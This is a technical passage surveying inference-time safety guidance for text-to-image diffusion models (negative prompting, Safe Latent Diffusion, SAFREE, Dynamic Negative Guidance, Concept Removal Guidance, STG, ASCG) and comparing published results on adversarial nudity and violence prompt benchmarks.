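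As a result, if a request matches the negative prompt word for word, the two predictions are equal and the second formula reduces to ε(x_t, c), the plain prediction for the harmful request. Negative prompting then cancels the extra emphasis from classifier-free guidance but not the request itself. With three predictions and a separate λ of 1 + w, the result would be the prediction for no prompt.

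Papers do not always make clear which version they tested. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh et al., 2026) defines negative prompting with the first formula but reports the same running time for it as for the unguided model, which suggests that the experiments used the second.

Neither version needs a gradient calculation, because the difference between two predictions already approximates a gradient. By Bayes' rule,

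ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t) ≈ −√(1−ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(c_neg | x_t)

The right-hand side contains the gradient that classifier guidance would take from a separate classifier for the unwanted concept. Here the diffusion model acts as that classifier and needs only forward passes, which keeps memory use low. The model was also trained on noisy samples at every noise level, so it can process x_t directly, without first estimating the clean sample.

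### Why a fixed push is strongest in the wrong place

Guidance away from a concept should be strong when the sample is close to it and weaken as the sample moves away. Koulischer and colleagues show that negative prompting with a fixed strength can do the opposite.

For example, suppose each image is a single number. Half the images lie around −2 and are acceptable, the other half lie around 2 and are unwanted, and both groups have a variance of 1. The probability p that an image at x is unwanted is then sigmoid(4x). Negative prompting pushes with the gradient of log p, which is 4(1 − p). To sample only acceptable images, the push should come from the gradient of log(1 − p), whose size is 4p.

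| Position of the sample | p | Push from negative prompting (λ = 1) | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the centre of the unwanted group | 0.9997 | 0.001 | 4.0 |
| 0, halfway between the groups | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −2, the centre of the acceptable group | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 0.001 |

Negative prompting hardly pushes images in the middle of the unwanted group, because p is already close to 1 there and log p is almost flat, but it pushes at full strength in the middle of the acceptable group. The distribution it targets is centred near −6, where the original distribution had almost no images.

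Negative prompting targets p(x)/p(c_neg | x)^λ. Dividing by a probability that approaches zero favours images as unlike the concept as possible, and the result is sometimes not a valid distribution. The correct target is p(x) · (1 − p(c_neg | x)), which only removes the unwanted images.

Koulischer and colleagues warn against reading too much into such examples. Their own examples use one or two dimensions and well-separated groups, whereas real images overlap in complicated ways, and negative prompting is useful in practice. But they did find traces of the fault in Stable Diffusion 2. When they asked for a medieval feast with the unrelated negative prompt "kids playing football", the people disappeared from the hall, probably because of the word "kids". A safety prompt that a service applies to every request could change harmless images in similar ways.

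One remedy is to train a replacement for the empty prompt. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that computes this replacement from the user's prompt embedding. For harmless prompts, the network learns to reproduce the effect of the empty prompt, so classifier-free guidance works as usual. For harmful prompts, it learns to produce an embedding that reverses the direction of guidance. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, but the network needs training data labeled harmless or harmful, and it bases its correction on the prompt alone.

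### When a negative prompt takes effect

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined when negative prompts take effect, using cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word has an effect. In Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps, attention for the word "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

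Negative prompts act with a delay because the denoiser makes its two predictions separately from the same noisy sample, and the formula combines them only by subtraction. A negative prompt therefore cannot act on a face until the ordinary prompt has begun to produce one. Across ten pairs of prompts, the effect of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, while that of adjectives such as "rusty" levelled off at about step 10, when there was an object to describe.

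Ban and colleagues suggest that removal works by cancellation, in which the negative prediction contains the same object in the same place and subtracting it erases the object. In one failed case, attention reached the object only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and the subtraction changed only fine details.

They also found that a negative prompt can create the object it names. Applying "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps put glasses on a person who would otherwise have had none. When the negative prompt stayed on, the object did not appear. In their explanation, subtracting a pattern from a plain background leaves an imprint of it, which the ordinary prediction then begins to fill in. The filling-in continues after the negative prompt stops, they say, because successive noise predictions are very similar.

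This is a reason to be cautious about guidance that runs early and then stops, as in Safety-Guided Flow. However, nobody has shown that pushing away from stored images has the same effect.

Negative prompting worked best when it started around step 5. Removing an object took about ten steps of negative prompting from the first step but only about four from the sixth, and starting after step 11 no longer worked. Ban and colleagues therefore applied it only from step 5 to step 15 and tested this window on objects in images from 1,000 prompts in each of six collections. Using the multimodal model GPT-4V to check the results, they found that the window removed 54% of the objects, compared with 63% for negative prompting at every step. (The paper's caption swaps these figures, but the 85% ratio it reports fits only this order.) The window's image was closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.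 This trade-off suits image editing, but the missed removals may be unacceptable in a safety system.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, designed an early form of negative guidance for safety. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction for a harmful text. The default text lists 20 terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "cruelty". The combined prediction is

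ε̂ = ε(x_t) + s · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t) − μ · (ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t))]

where s is the usual guidance scale. The weight μ is separate for each number in the latent, so SLD can push some parts of the image and leave others alone. It depends on the difference d between the prompt's prediction and the harmful one at that position:

μ = min(1, |a · d|) if d is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where a is a safety scale. (The paper's equation has "max" in place of "min", but its text describes a weight with an upper limit of 1, and Koulischer and colleagues also write "min".)

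The push is meant to apply only where the prompt leads towards harmful content. The formula does this rather crudely, because it compares the signed difference between the two predictions, d, with the threshold, rather than the size of the difference. With a scale of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.01, a d of 0.05 gives no push, but a d of −0.2 gives a full push even though the predictions are further apart. If d is negative as often as positive for a harmless prompt, about half the numbers in the latent still receive a push.

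SLD also has a warm-up period without guidance, which lets the layout form first. A momentum term adds a running average of earlier corrections to the current one. The average builds up during the warm-up, so parts of the image that have consistently moved towards harm are corrected more strongly once guidance begins. Schramowski and colleagues provided four settings and tested them on I2P, where unguided Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time.

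| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum weight | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood but not severe injuries. For nudity, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings add more, such as a dress. The 9% for the maximum setting is about the same as the judges' false-positive rate, so many of those images may be harmless. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the library's defaults as a scale of 1,000, a warm-up of 10 steps and a threshold of 0.01, which match the medium setting.

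The medium and strong warm-ups fit Ban and colleagues' timing well, since step 5 of 30 corresponds to about step 8 of 50. The maximum setting has no warm-up, and its threshold is so high that nearly every number in the latent qualifies. If μ is 1 everywhere and momentum is left out, the formula becomes

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + s · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c_neg)]

Replacing the empty prompt gives the same expression with ε(x_t, c_neg) as the first term. This explains why the maximum setting often behaves much like ordinary negative prompting, as Schramowski and colleagues found. But SLD leaves the negative prompt free for users, who often use it to improve their images.

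### SAFREE

SAFREE edits the prompt instead of subtracting a prediction. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of harmful phrases and treat their embeddings as directions that span a "toxic" subspace. The method then works as follows:

1. It removes one token at a time from the user's prompt, averages the embeddings of the remaining tokens, and measures how far that average lies from the subspace.
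2. It flags a token if removing it leaves the average more than 1% further from the subspace than removing the other tokens does, on average.
3. It projects each flagged token's embedding so that the part lying in the toxic subspace disappears, then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the toxic direction lies along the first axis. The prompt has three tokens: "photo" at (0, 1), "garden" at (0.2, 1) and "naked" at (1, 0.2). The average of the remaining two embeddings is 0.6 from the toxic axis if "photo" or "garden" is removed, and 1.0 from it if "naked" is removed. SAFREE therefore flags only "naked" and changes its embedding to (0, 0.2).

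SAFREE's test compares each token with the others in the same prompt, so it has no fixed standard of harm. In a harmless prompt, it may flag whichever token is nearest the subspace. If an adversarial prompt spreads its harmful meaning evenly over many tokens, the test may flag none of them because none stands out enough.

Projection reduces image quality less than deletion does. When Yoon, Yu and colleagues replaced flagged tokens with empty ones, FID was 37.6, compared with 36.5 for projection, because the gaps disrupted the prompt. But deletion blocked more MMA-Diffusion attacks, with 51.2% succeeding, compared with 59.7% for projection.

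SAFREE also decides how many steps should use the edited prompt:

number of steps = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(original embedding, projected embedding))

The more the projection changes the prompt embedding, the longer the edited version stays in use, but the range is narrow. The formula gives 5 steps if the two embeddings point the same way, 7 if they are at right angles and 9 if they are opposite. A prompt with one falsely flagged word therefore uses the edited embedding for about as long as many harmful prompts do.

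The last component, latent re-attention, compares the denoiser's internal features under the original and edited prompts. It weakens the low-frequency features, which carry overall structure and colour, wherever the edited prompt has made them stronger. This step uses the emerging image but does not estimate how harmful it is. The choice of tokens and the number of steps depend only on the prompt. Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), by contrast, scores the clean estimate for harm.

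### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), corrects the fault in fixed negative prompting. It starts from the correct target, p(x) · (1 − p), where p is now short for p(c_neg | x_t). The chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] · ∇ log p

Negative prompting already supplies ∇ log p, so DNG only has to multiply the push by the odds:

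ε̂ = ε(x_t) − λ₀ · [p / (1 − p)] · [ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t)]

For text-to-image generation, the prediction for the user's prompt replaces ε(x_t). The Safe Denoiser uses the same odds to weight its push away from stored images.

| p | Weight p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The push almost vanishes when the concept is unlikely. When p is close to 1, a small error in p has a large effect. For example, an estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.9 makes the push 11 times as strong.

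This would cause no problem with exact values, because ∇ log p shrinks as the odds grow. In the one-number example, the odds at x = 2 are about 2,981 and the gradient is 0.0013, so their product is the correct push of 4. But the two factors come from separate estimates, so their errors do not cancel. If the gradient were wrong by 0.01, the push would be wrong by about 30. DNG therefore keeps p between a minimum and a maximum.

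To estimate p, DNG tracks the sample as it moves. After each step, it compares the new sample with two forecasts of where the step should have led, one from the ordinary prediction (μ) and one from the prediction for the unwanted concept (μ_neg):

log p_new = log p_old + (‖x − μ‖² − ‖x − μ_neg‖²) / 2σ²

where x is the new sample and σ² is the variance of the fresh noise at that step. If the sample lands closer to the forecast for the unwanted concept, p rises. Suppose that p is 0.01, σ² is 0.02 and the squared distance to the ordinary forecast is 0.50. If the squared distance to the other forecast is 0.48, p rises to 0.016, but if it is 0.60, p falls to 0.0008.

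Large falls are common because a model prompted for the wrong concept can predict very poorly. DNG compensates by shrinking the difference and adding a small upward bias. The derivation also assumes a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, which standard DDIM does not.

The evidence on text-to-image generation is slight. Koulischer and colleagues tested five prompts, chose settings for each one, and did not use a detector to check that the unwanted objects were gone. They also warn that the method reduces the user's control, because a higher starting strength does not always produce a larger change.

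Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own version of DNG on nudity. Raising λ₀ from 1 to 10 increased the success rate of P4D, a set of adversarial prompts, from 51.7% to 64.2%. They argue that p is hard to estimate for an open-ended concept, because "everything except nudity" is not a single alternative that a model can represent. The estimate often stayed well below 1, which left the weight close to zero. Increasing the setting that controls how strongly p responds to each comparison lowered the attack success rate to 12.6%, but high values often left harmless images blurred or oversaturated.

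### Concept Removal Guidance

Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) replaces the odds with a measure of "concept presence", calculated from the same three noise predictions that SLD uses. At the current step, the measure is

(k/2) · (‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)‖² − ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c_neg)‖²)

This value is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the harmful prediction than to the unprompted one. Choi and colleagues derive it by comparing the clean estimates that the three predictions imply, and k sets the weight of this look-ahead. CRG then adds a weighted average of the same comparison over the earlier steps to get the presence, CP.

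If CP is at or below a threshold τ, CRG leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings CP down to τ. CP changes linearly with the prediction, so there is an exact solution:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, c) − ω · [ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t)]

ω = (CP − τ) / (k · ‖ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t)‖²)

The direction is the same as in negative prompting, and the weight ω is proportional to the excess over the threshold.

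Suppose the prediction is (0, 0) without a prompt, (1, 0) for the harmful text and (0.8, 0.5) for the user's prompt. With k = 2 and no earlier steps, the presence is 0.89 − 0.29 = 0.6. If τ is 0.2, the weight is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, and the corrected prediction is (0.6, 0.5). Its presence is exactly 0.2, and the second number, which is unrelated to the harm, stays the same.

In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by an extra factor, 1.8 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because this removes the concept more reliably. This makes the correction larger than the minimum needed to meet the threshold. In the example, the corrected prediction becomes (0.44, 0.5) and the presence falls to −0.12.

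As the model becomes more certain, the odds grow without limit, but CRG's weight does not. The weight divides by the squared distance between the harmful and unprompted predictions, so it could still become large if the two were nearly equal while the average from earlier steps kept CP above the threshold.

The threshold τ is no easier to transfer between models than the threshold of a harm score. Choi and colleagues used a τ of 30 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, 75 for SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3, where they also used a much larger k. On v1.4, lowering τ from 45 to 0 reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks from 21.4% to 7.9%. It also raised the FID between guided and unguided images on everyday captions from 31 to 52, which means that guidance changed harmless images considerably more.

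### How this differs from classifier guidance

Negative prompting and classifier guidance both follow the gradient of a log-probability or score, but their knowledge of harm comes from different sources, and they measure different things as the image forms.

| Method | Source of knowledge about harm | What sets the strength | Denoiser predictions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting, replacing the empty prompt | The diffusion model | Fixed | 2 |
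| Negative prompting, subtracting a direction | The diffusion model | Fixed | 3 |
| SLD | The diffusion model | Differences between predictions at each position | 3 |
| SAFREE | The text encoder | The user's prompt | 3 with re-attention |
| DNG | The diffusion model | The sample's path so far | 3 |
| CRG | The diffusion model | The path so far and the current clean estimate | 3 |
| STG | A separate scoring model | The score of the decoded clean estimate | 2, plus a gradient and a second run for each correction |

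A negative prompt has whatever meaning the diffusion model learned from captioned web images, which can include the biases that make the model unsafe. When Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "Japanese body" for 50 countries, more than 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. SLD's strong setting reduced these figures to 12% for Japan and 9% on average, but the countries whose images showed the most nudity before guidance still tended to show more of it afterwards.

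Schramowski and colleagues also advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, since a model that has never learned a concept may be unable to steer away from it. This was not yet a problem in their test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images. SLD's maximum setting still reduced the share of inappropriate images on the sexual prompts from 29% to 5%, perhaps partly because the text encoder's training data had not gone through the same filter.

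A nudity detector is trained on its own labelled images, so its errors should differ from the generator's. CLIP similarity is less independent of the generator, because both models were trained on web captions and Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder.

Fixed negative prompting recalculates the harmful direction from the noisy sample at every step, but it never estimates whether the image is becoming harmful. DNG and CRG estimate this with a model that can process noisy samples. A detector works only once the estimate of the clean image is recognisable, but it can then respond to exposed skin or a weapon regardless of what caused it to appear. CRG's presence measure correlated strongly with NudeNet's confidence on images from two sets of adversarial prompts and from everyday captions, but Choi and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for the named concept, not a definite sign of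 harm.

Often the user's prompt does not name the harm. An automatic text classifier rated only 1.5% of I2P's prompts as toxic, yet more than a third of the images generated from the full set were inappropriate. This problem affects SAFREE the most, because it looks for harmful meaning in the prompt's tokens. SAFREE can catch some disguised wording, since even unreadable adversarial text has an embedding, but it can't catch harm that the model adds to an innocent request. The methods that compare noise predictions can react to such additions. In one of Koulischer and colleagues' tests, the prompt described a British breakfast without mentioning eggs, and DNG removed the egg that Stable Diffusion had added.

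None of these methods can reliably remove a harm that the developer left out of the negative prompt. On one set of violence prompts, CRG with nudity terms lowered the share of violent images only from 99% to 87%, while CRG with terms such as "blood" and "weapon" lowered it to 30%. A nudity detector would likewise miss harms other than nudity.

Even when the developer names a harm, the choice of words affects the results. Choi and colleagues chose the nudity terms that they measured as most present in images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets they then used to test the method. With eight terms from the language model Grok instead, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion.

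## Testing guidance and comparing it with negative prompting

Negative prompting needs no scoring model or gradient, and its simplest version adds no running time, so classifier guidance must outperform it to justify the extra computation. Two teams have compared the approaches directly on nudity, and they disagree about whether Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) beats negative prompting. Na and colleagues, who developed STG, found that it does. Choi and colleagues reran both in 2026 and found that negative prompting beat STG, and that their own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), did far better than either.

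### Designing the test

A test needs harmful prompts to measure safety and harmless prompts to measure damage to ordinary output. For nudity, researchers commonly use Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt, P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell also has violence prompts, and I2P covers a wider range of harms. Most harmless prompts are captions from COCO. Choi and colleagues also used PartiPrompts, whose 1,632 prompts range from simple descriptions to complicated scenes. It makes sense to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as descriptions of swimmers or wrestlers, because guidance is most likely to start by mistake on those.

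Each method should start from the same noise for a given prompt, so that any difference between two images comes from the methods and the tester can count the prompts on which only one of them failed. The tester should also repeat the whole comparison with new noise, as Na and colleagues did three times. Many prompt sets are small. The version of Ring-A-Bell that Na and colleagues used has 95 nudity prompts, and a failure rate of 30% measured on 95 images has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

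Generating several images per prompt better shows what a persistent user could obtain. Xue and colleagues generated ten for each I2P prompt. With unguided FLUX.1 Dev, their detectors flagged 24.7% of the images, but 54.0% of the prompts produced at least one flagged image. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce flagged images, that share would have been about 94%, so the harm was concentrated in certain prompts.

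The judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the gradient, because guidance can lower a detector's score without removing the harm. The judge's input should also not reveal which method made an image. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, withholds that information from its evaluator.

Stronger guidance is usually safer but does more damage, so comparing one method at full strength with another at half strength mostly measures the effect of the settings. The tester should run each method at several strengths, plot safety against damage, and compare the methods at equal damage. Harmless prompts are best for measuring that damage. On harmful prompts, prior preservation is meaningful only alongside the defence success rate, because a method that does nothing gets a perfect preservation score of 1.

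### The STG comparison

Na and colleagues follow most of these rules. In the nudity tests, they ran STG at five settings, Safe Data Guidance (SDG) at five strengths, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at three of its published settings, and DUO, a retraining method, at five strengths. For negative prompting, they replaced the empty prompt with a negative one. This method has only one setting when the guidance scale is fixed, so they compare a single point with STG's curve.

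STG had the best combination of defence success and prior preservation on both sets of nudity prompts and on the violence prompts. Of the other methods, DUO did best on nudity but less well on violence, which Na and colleagues attribute to the many forms violence can take.

The violence test is a fairer comparison than the nudity test. The text-based methods received the same words that STG's CLIP score used, so STG's lead cannot come from a better description of the harm. For nudity, STG used a specialised detector, while the text-based methods used a list of 17 terms, some of which, such as "Libido" and "Sexual Orientation", don't describe anything visible.

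The table shows what the nudity safeguards did to everyday captions. FID here is the distance from real photographs.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| STG | 22.00 | 31.14 |
| SLD, medium setting | 24.32 | 31.29 |
| Negative prompting | 24.83 | 31.01 |
| SDG | 26.90 | 29.97 |
| SAFREE | 28.39 | 30.27 |

STG has a lower FID than the unguided model. This doesn't mean that individual images improved, because FID compares whole sets of images, and STG's images matched their captions slightly less well than the unguided model's. STG and negative prompting have almost the same CLIP score. SDG did worse than negative prompting on both measures, although it used the same detector as STG. These results cover one setting per method, taken from the middle of the range for STG and SDG.

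STG kept its lead on nudity when the Falcons.ai classifier was used to evaluate the outputs. It also kept that lead when Na and colleagues replaced the DDIM sampler with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step.

The correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's violence ratings does not confirm the rates themselves, because two judges would have a correlation of 1 even if one flagged exactly half as many images as the other in every test. GPT-4o is the more independent judge, since Q16 is built on CLIP, the model that guided the sampler.

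### The rerun with CRG

Choi and colleagues tested 14 safeguards on Stable Diffusion v1.4, counting SLD's three settings separately. The table gives attack success rates for nudity, as judged by NudeNet, and the effect on everyday captions. Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG) adjusts the strength of negative prompting according to the estimated probability of the unwanted concept.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, three versions | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
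|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 90–93% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| STG | 27–33% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 29.53 | 65.4 |
| Negative prompting | 17–21% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 20–22% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| CRG | 1–2% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.1 |

Negative prompting beat STG on every set except P4D, where they tied. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. STG failed on 131 more of the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts than negative prompting did. The Ring-A-Bell rates fit 95 prompts per version, which would mean STG failed on 9 to 11 more images on each version.

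If anything, the judge should have been biased towards STG, because STG uses NudeNet for guidance on nudity, while CRG and negative prompting use no detector.

CRG also blocks more attacks than negative prompting when the two methods affect image quality and prompt alignment about equally. With its threshold lowered to 0, CRG had an FID of 52.1 and a CLIP score of 30.42, almost the same as negative prompting. At that threshold, its attack success rates were 2.1% on P4D, 1.3% on UnlearnDiff and 7.9% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 33.8%, 18.3% and 45.3% for negative prompting.

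### Why the two papers disagree

The two tests used the same generator with 50 steps, but they differed in at least five other ways.

| | Na and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | DDIM, with a DDPM check | DDPM |
| Unsafe image | NudeNet detects any of four nudity labels | NudeNet score above 0.6 |
| FID reference | Real photographs | The unguided model's own images |
| Negative prompt | 17 terms | 7 terms |
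| STG settings | Published | Not stated |

STG can have the best FID in one paper and the second-worst in the other because the papers use different reference images. One compares the guided images with real photographs, which measures realism, while the other compares them with the unguided model's images, which measures how much guidance changed them. In the second case, a realistic but different picture counts as damage.

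FID values are not comparable between papers, even when the reference is the same. Kil and colleagues, in their test of ASCG, and Choi and colleagues both compared guided images with Stable Diffusion v1.4's own output. For SAFREE, Kil and colleagues reported an FID of 8.96, while Choi and colleagues reported 55.79. A difference in the number of images may explain much of this gap, because FID tends to be higher for small sets.

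The CLIP scores are easier to compare. STG lowered the score by 0.82 in Na and colleagues' test and 1.57 in the rerun, while negative prompting lowered it by 0.95 and 0.61, respectively. The two tests' results for harmless images therefore do conflict, though less than the FID values suggest.

The sampler is unlikely to have reversed the ranking, since STG kept its lead when Na and colleagues tested with DDPM. Conversely, Choi and colleagues tested with a deterministic sampler and found that CRG still beat negative prompting by a wide margin, but they did not include STG.

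**The detector cut-off** is also an unlikely cause. A cut-off of 0.6 excludes weak detections, and STG works by lowering the detector's confidence. The higher cut-off should therefore have helped STG more than it helped methods that do not use the detector.

**The wording of the negative prompt** could change the ranking. The 17 terms came from SAFREE. When Choi and colleagues ran SAFREE with the 7 terms instead, its attack success rate fell from 52.9% to 42.3% on P4D, from 27.5% to 23.2% on UnlearnDiff and from 61.1% to 57.0% on MMA-Diffusion. They did not test the 17 terms with plain negative prompting. If the switch helped negative prompting as much as it helped SAFREE on P4D, it would account for most of negative prompting's lead over STG on Ring-A-Bell. The exact choice of terms seems to matter less once they are reasonably concrete. Negative prompting did slightly better with the 8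 terms from Grok than with the 7 terms on all three sets.

**STG's settings** could also change the ranking, and they are the most likely source of its poor result. STG left detectable nudity in 8% to 21% of images in Na and colleagues' timing test but 27% to 33% in the rerun, which also did more damage to harmless images. A stronger correction would normally do more damage but improve safety, so strength alone can't explain why the rerun was worse on both. The threshold, the guided steps or the scoring model may also have differed.

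Published results for two older methods, SLD and SAFREE, vary as much as those for STG. The next table adds figures from the ASCG paper and from *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which proposes an addition to both methods. All are attack success rates for nudity on some version of Ring-A-Bell, measured with NudeNet.

| Source | No guidance | SLD | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | 92% | 24% | 64% |
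| Choi and colleagues | 90–93% | 68–80% (maximum setting) | 37–53% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 80% | 48% | 28% |
| Kil and colleagues | 68% | 49% (maximum setting) | 9% |

SLD did much better than SAFREE in Na and colleagues' test and worse in the other three. Na and colleagues attribute their low result for SAFREE to using Ring-A-Bell's official prompts, which are harder than the version in SAFREE's paper. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues' prompts succeeded against the unguided model just as often. The figures in *Decoupled Safety Control* are identical to those in the Safety-Guided Flow paper, so both sets probably come from one measurement.

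In each of these papers, the best overall results come from the researchers' own method or a combination that includes it. This need not be unfair, since people know best how to tune what they built, but another team's rerun can make a method look much worse than it is. When Xue and colleagues adapted SAFREE to FLUX.1 Dev, the share of unsafe images rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, their version lowered the share from 45.7% to 36.8%.

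### Removing an artist's style

Both papers tested removing the styles of Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan, with 20 prompts for the target artist and 80 for four other artists. GPT-4o chose which of the five artists had most likely made each image, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A good method makes the target artist hard to recognise and leaves the others recognisable.

| Source | Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other four recognised | McKernan recognised | Other four recognised |
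|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | No guidance | 100% | 89% | 90% | 71% |
| | SLD | 60% | 81% | 50% | 74% |
| | SAFREE | 45% | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| | SDG | 30% | 83% | 30% | 68% |
| | STG | 30% | 85% | 10% | 65% |
| Choi and colleagues | No guidance | 80% | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| | SAFREE | 40% | 74% | 20% | 64% |
| | Negative prompting | 40% | 74% | 20% | 65% |
| | DNG | 15% | 70% | 15% | 61% |
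| | CRG | 10% | 78% | 5% | 68% |

Neither paper tested STG against CRG, but SAFREE's results are similar in both papers, so the two tests are probably comparable. STG and CRG both removed Van Gogh's style better than SAFREE did. STG left Van Gogh recognisable in six of 20 images and CRG in two. For McKernan, the counts were two for STG and one for CRG. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, and STG kept the other artists more recognisable in the Van Gogh test.

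The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of method. Choi and colleagues also showed the Van Gogh images to 30 people, who recognised the artist in 25.9% of CRG's images and 37.6% of those made with negative prompting. GPT-4o recognised him in 10% and 40%, so CRG's advantage looked much larger when GPT-4o was the judge.

Two other multimodal models gave very different results for SAFREE. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised Van Gogh in 25% of SAFREE's images, and Qwen3-VL in 85%. SAFREE therefore ranks above negative prompting when Gemini is the evaluator and far below it when Qwen3-VL is.

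### ASCG and four-way judging

Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to sort images into four classes instead of two. "Safe" images show no nudity, "partial" ones show some exposure, "full" ones show explicit nudity, and "not relevant" ones no longer depict what the prompt described. Their success rate is the share of images classed as safe or partial. Each cell in the table lists this rate first, then the share classed as safe.

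| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.556 / 0.218 | 0.215 / 0.114 | 0.228 / 0.082 |
| SLD, maximum setting | 0.873 / 0.669 | 0.570 / 0.329 | 0.490 / 0.278 |
| ASCG | 0.887 / 0.408 | 0.835 / 0.392 | 0.590 / 0.162 |
| SAFREE | 0.901 / 0.754 | 0.772 / 0.582 | 0.755 / 0.548 |
| SAFREE + ASCG | 0.915 / 0.704 | 0.873 / 0.532 | 0.799 / 0.581 |

If partial exposure is acceptable, as it might be on an art platform, ASCG beats SLD on all three sets and SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell. If only fully safe images count, as might be the case for a children's service, SAFREE beats ASCG on all three sets, including by 0.754 to 0.408 on UnlearnDiff and 0.548 to 0.162 on MMA-Diffusion. Adding ASCG to SAFREE raised the success rate on all three sets but lowered the share of fully safe images on two of them.

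ASCG's advantage over SAFREE is that its images stay closer to the request. The share of irrelevant images was 1.4% for ASCG and 7.7% for SAFREE on UnlearnDiff, 7.6% and 10.1% on Ring-A-Bell, and 0.3% and 4.3% on MMA-Diffusion.

ASCG hardly works when measured with NudeNet, which flagged 69.7% of its images on UnlearnDiff and 69.6% on Ring-A-Bell, slightly more than for the unguided model. Kil and colleagues attribute this to NudeNet's oversensitivity and show examples of it flagging swimwear and sports clothing. But Qwen3-VL also found partial or full nudity in 57.8% of ASCG's UnlearnDiff images. For SAFREE on the same prompts, the figures were 14.1% with NudeNet and 16.9% with Qwen3-VL. Much of the apparent conflict between the two models' results therefore comes from counting partial nudity as a success.

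The comparison leaves out STG and plain negative prompting. The closest substitute is SLD's maximum setting, which often behaves much like negative prompting. ASCG produced fewer fully nude images than SLD on Ring-A-Bell (8.9% against 31.6%) and MMA-Diffusion (40.7% against 46.1%), but more on UnlearnDiff (9.9% against 6.3%).

### False alarms and ruined images

NudeNet raises many false positives, and their number depends on which labels count as nudity and what cut-off is used. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, while Na and colleagues count four, so an image of a barefoot man in swimming trunks could be unsafe in the first paper and safe in the second. Papers also use different cut-offs. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses 0.45 and adds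 a multimodal model as a second judge because of NudeNet's false positives.

The choice of detector can greatly change the measured rate of nudity. *TEA* (2026), which describes a way to remove concepts through the text encoder, compares NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a multimodal model fine-tuned for safety assessment. On the same images, generated by unguided FLUX.1 Dev from MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% and LlavaGuard 11.5%. After TEA's correction, many of the images that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. LlavaGuard may have missed some nudity, so the true rate could lie between the two figures.

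Detectors also miss nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual check of a nudity detector on images with obvious nudity. The detector's overall accuracy was only 68% to 73%, with both misses and false alarms.

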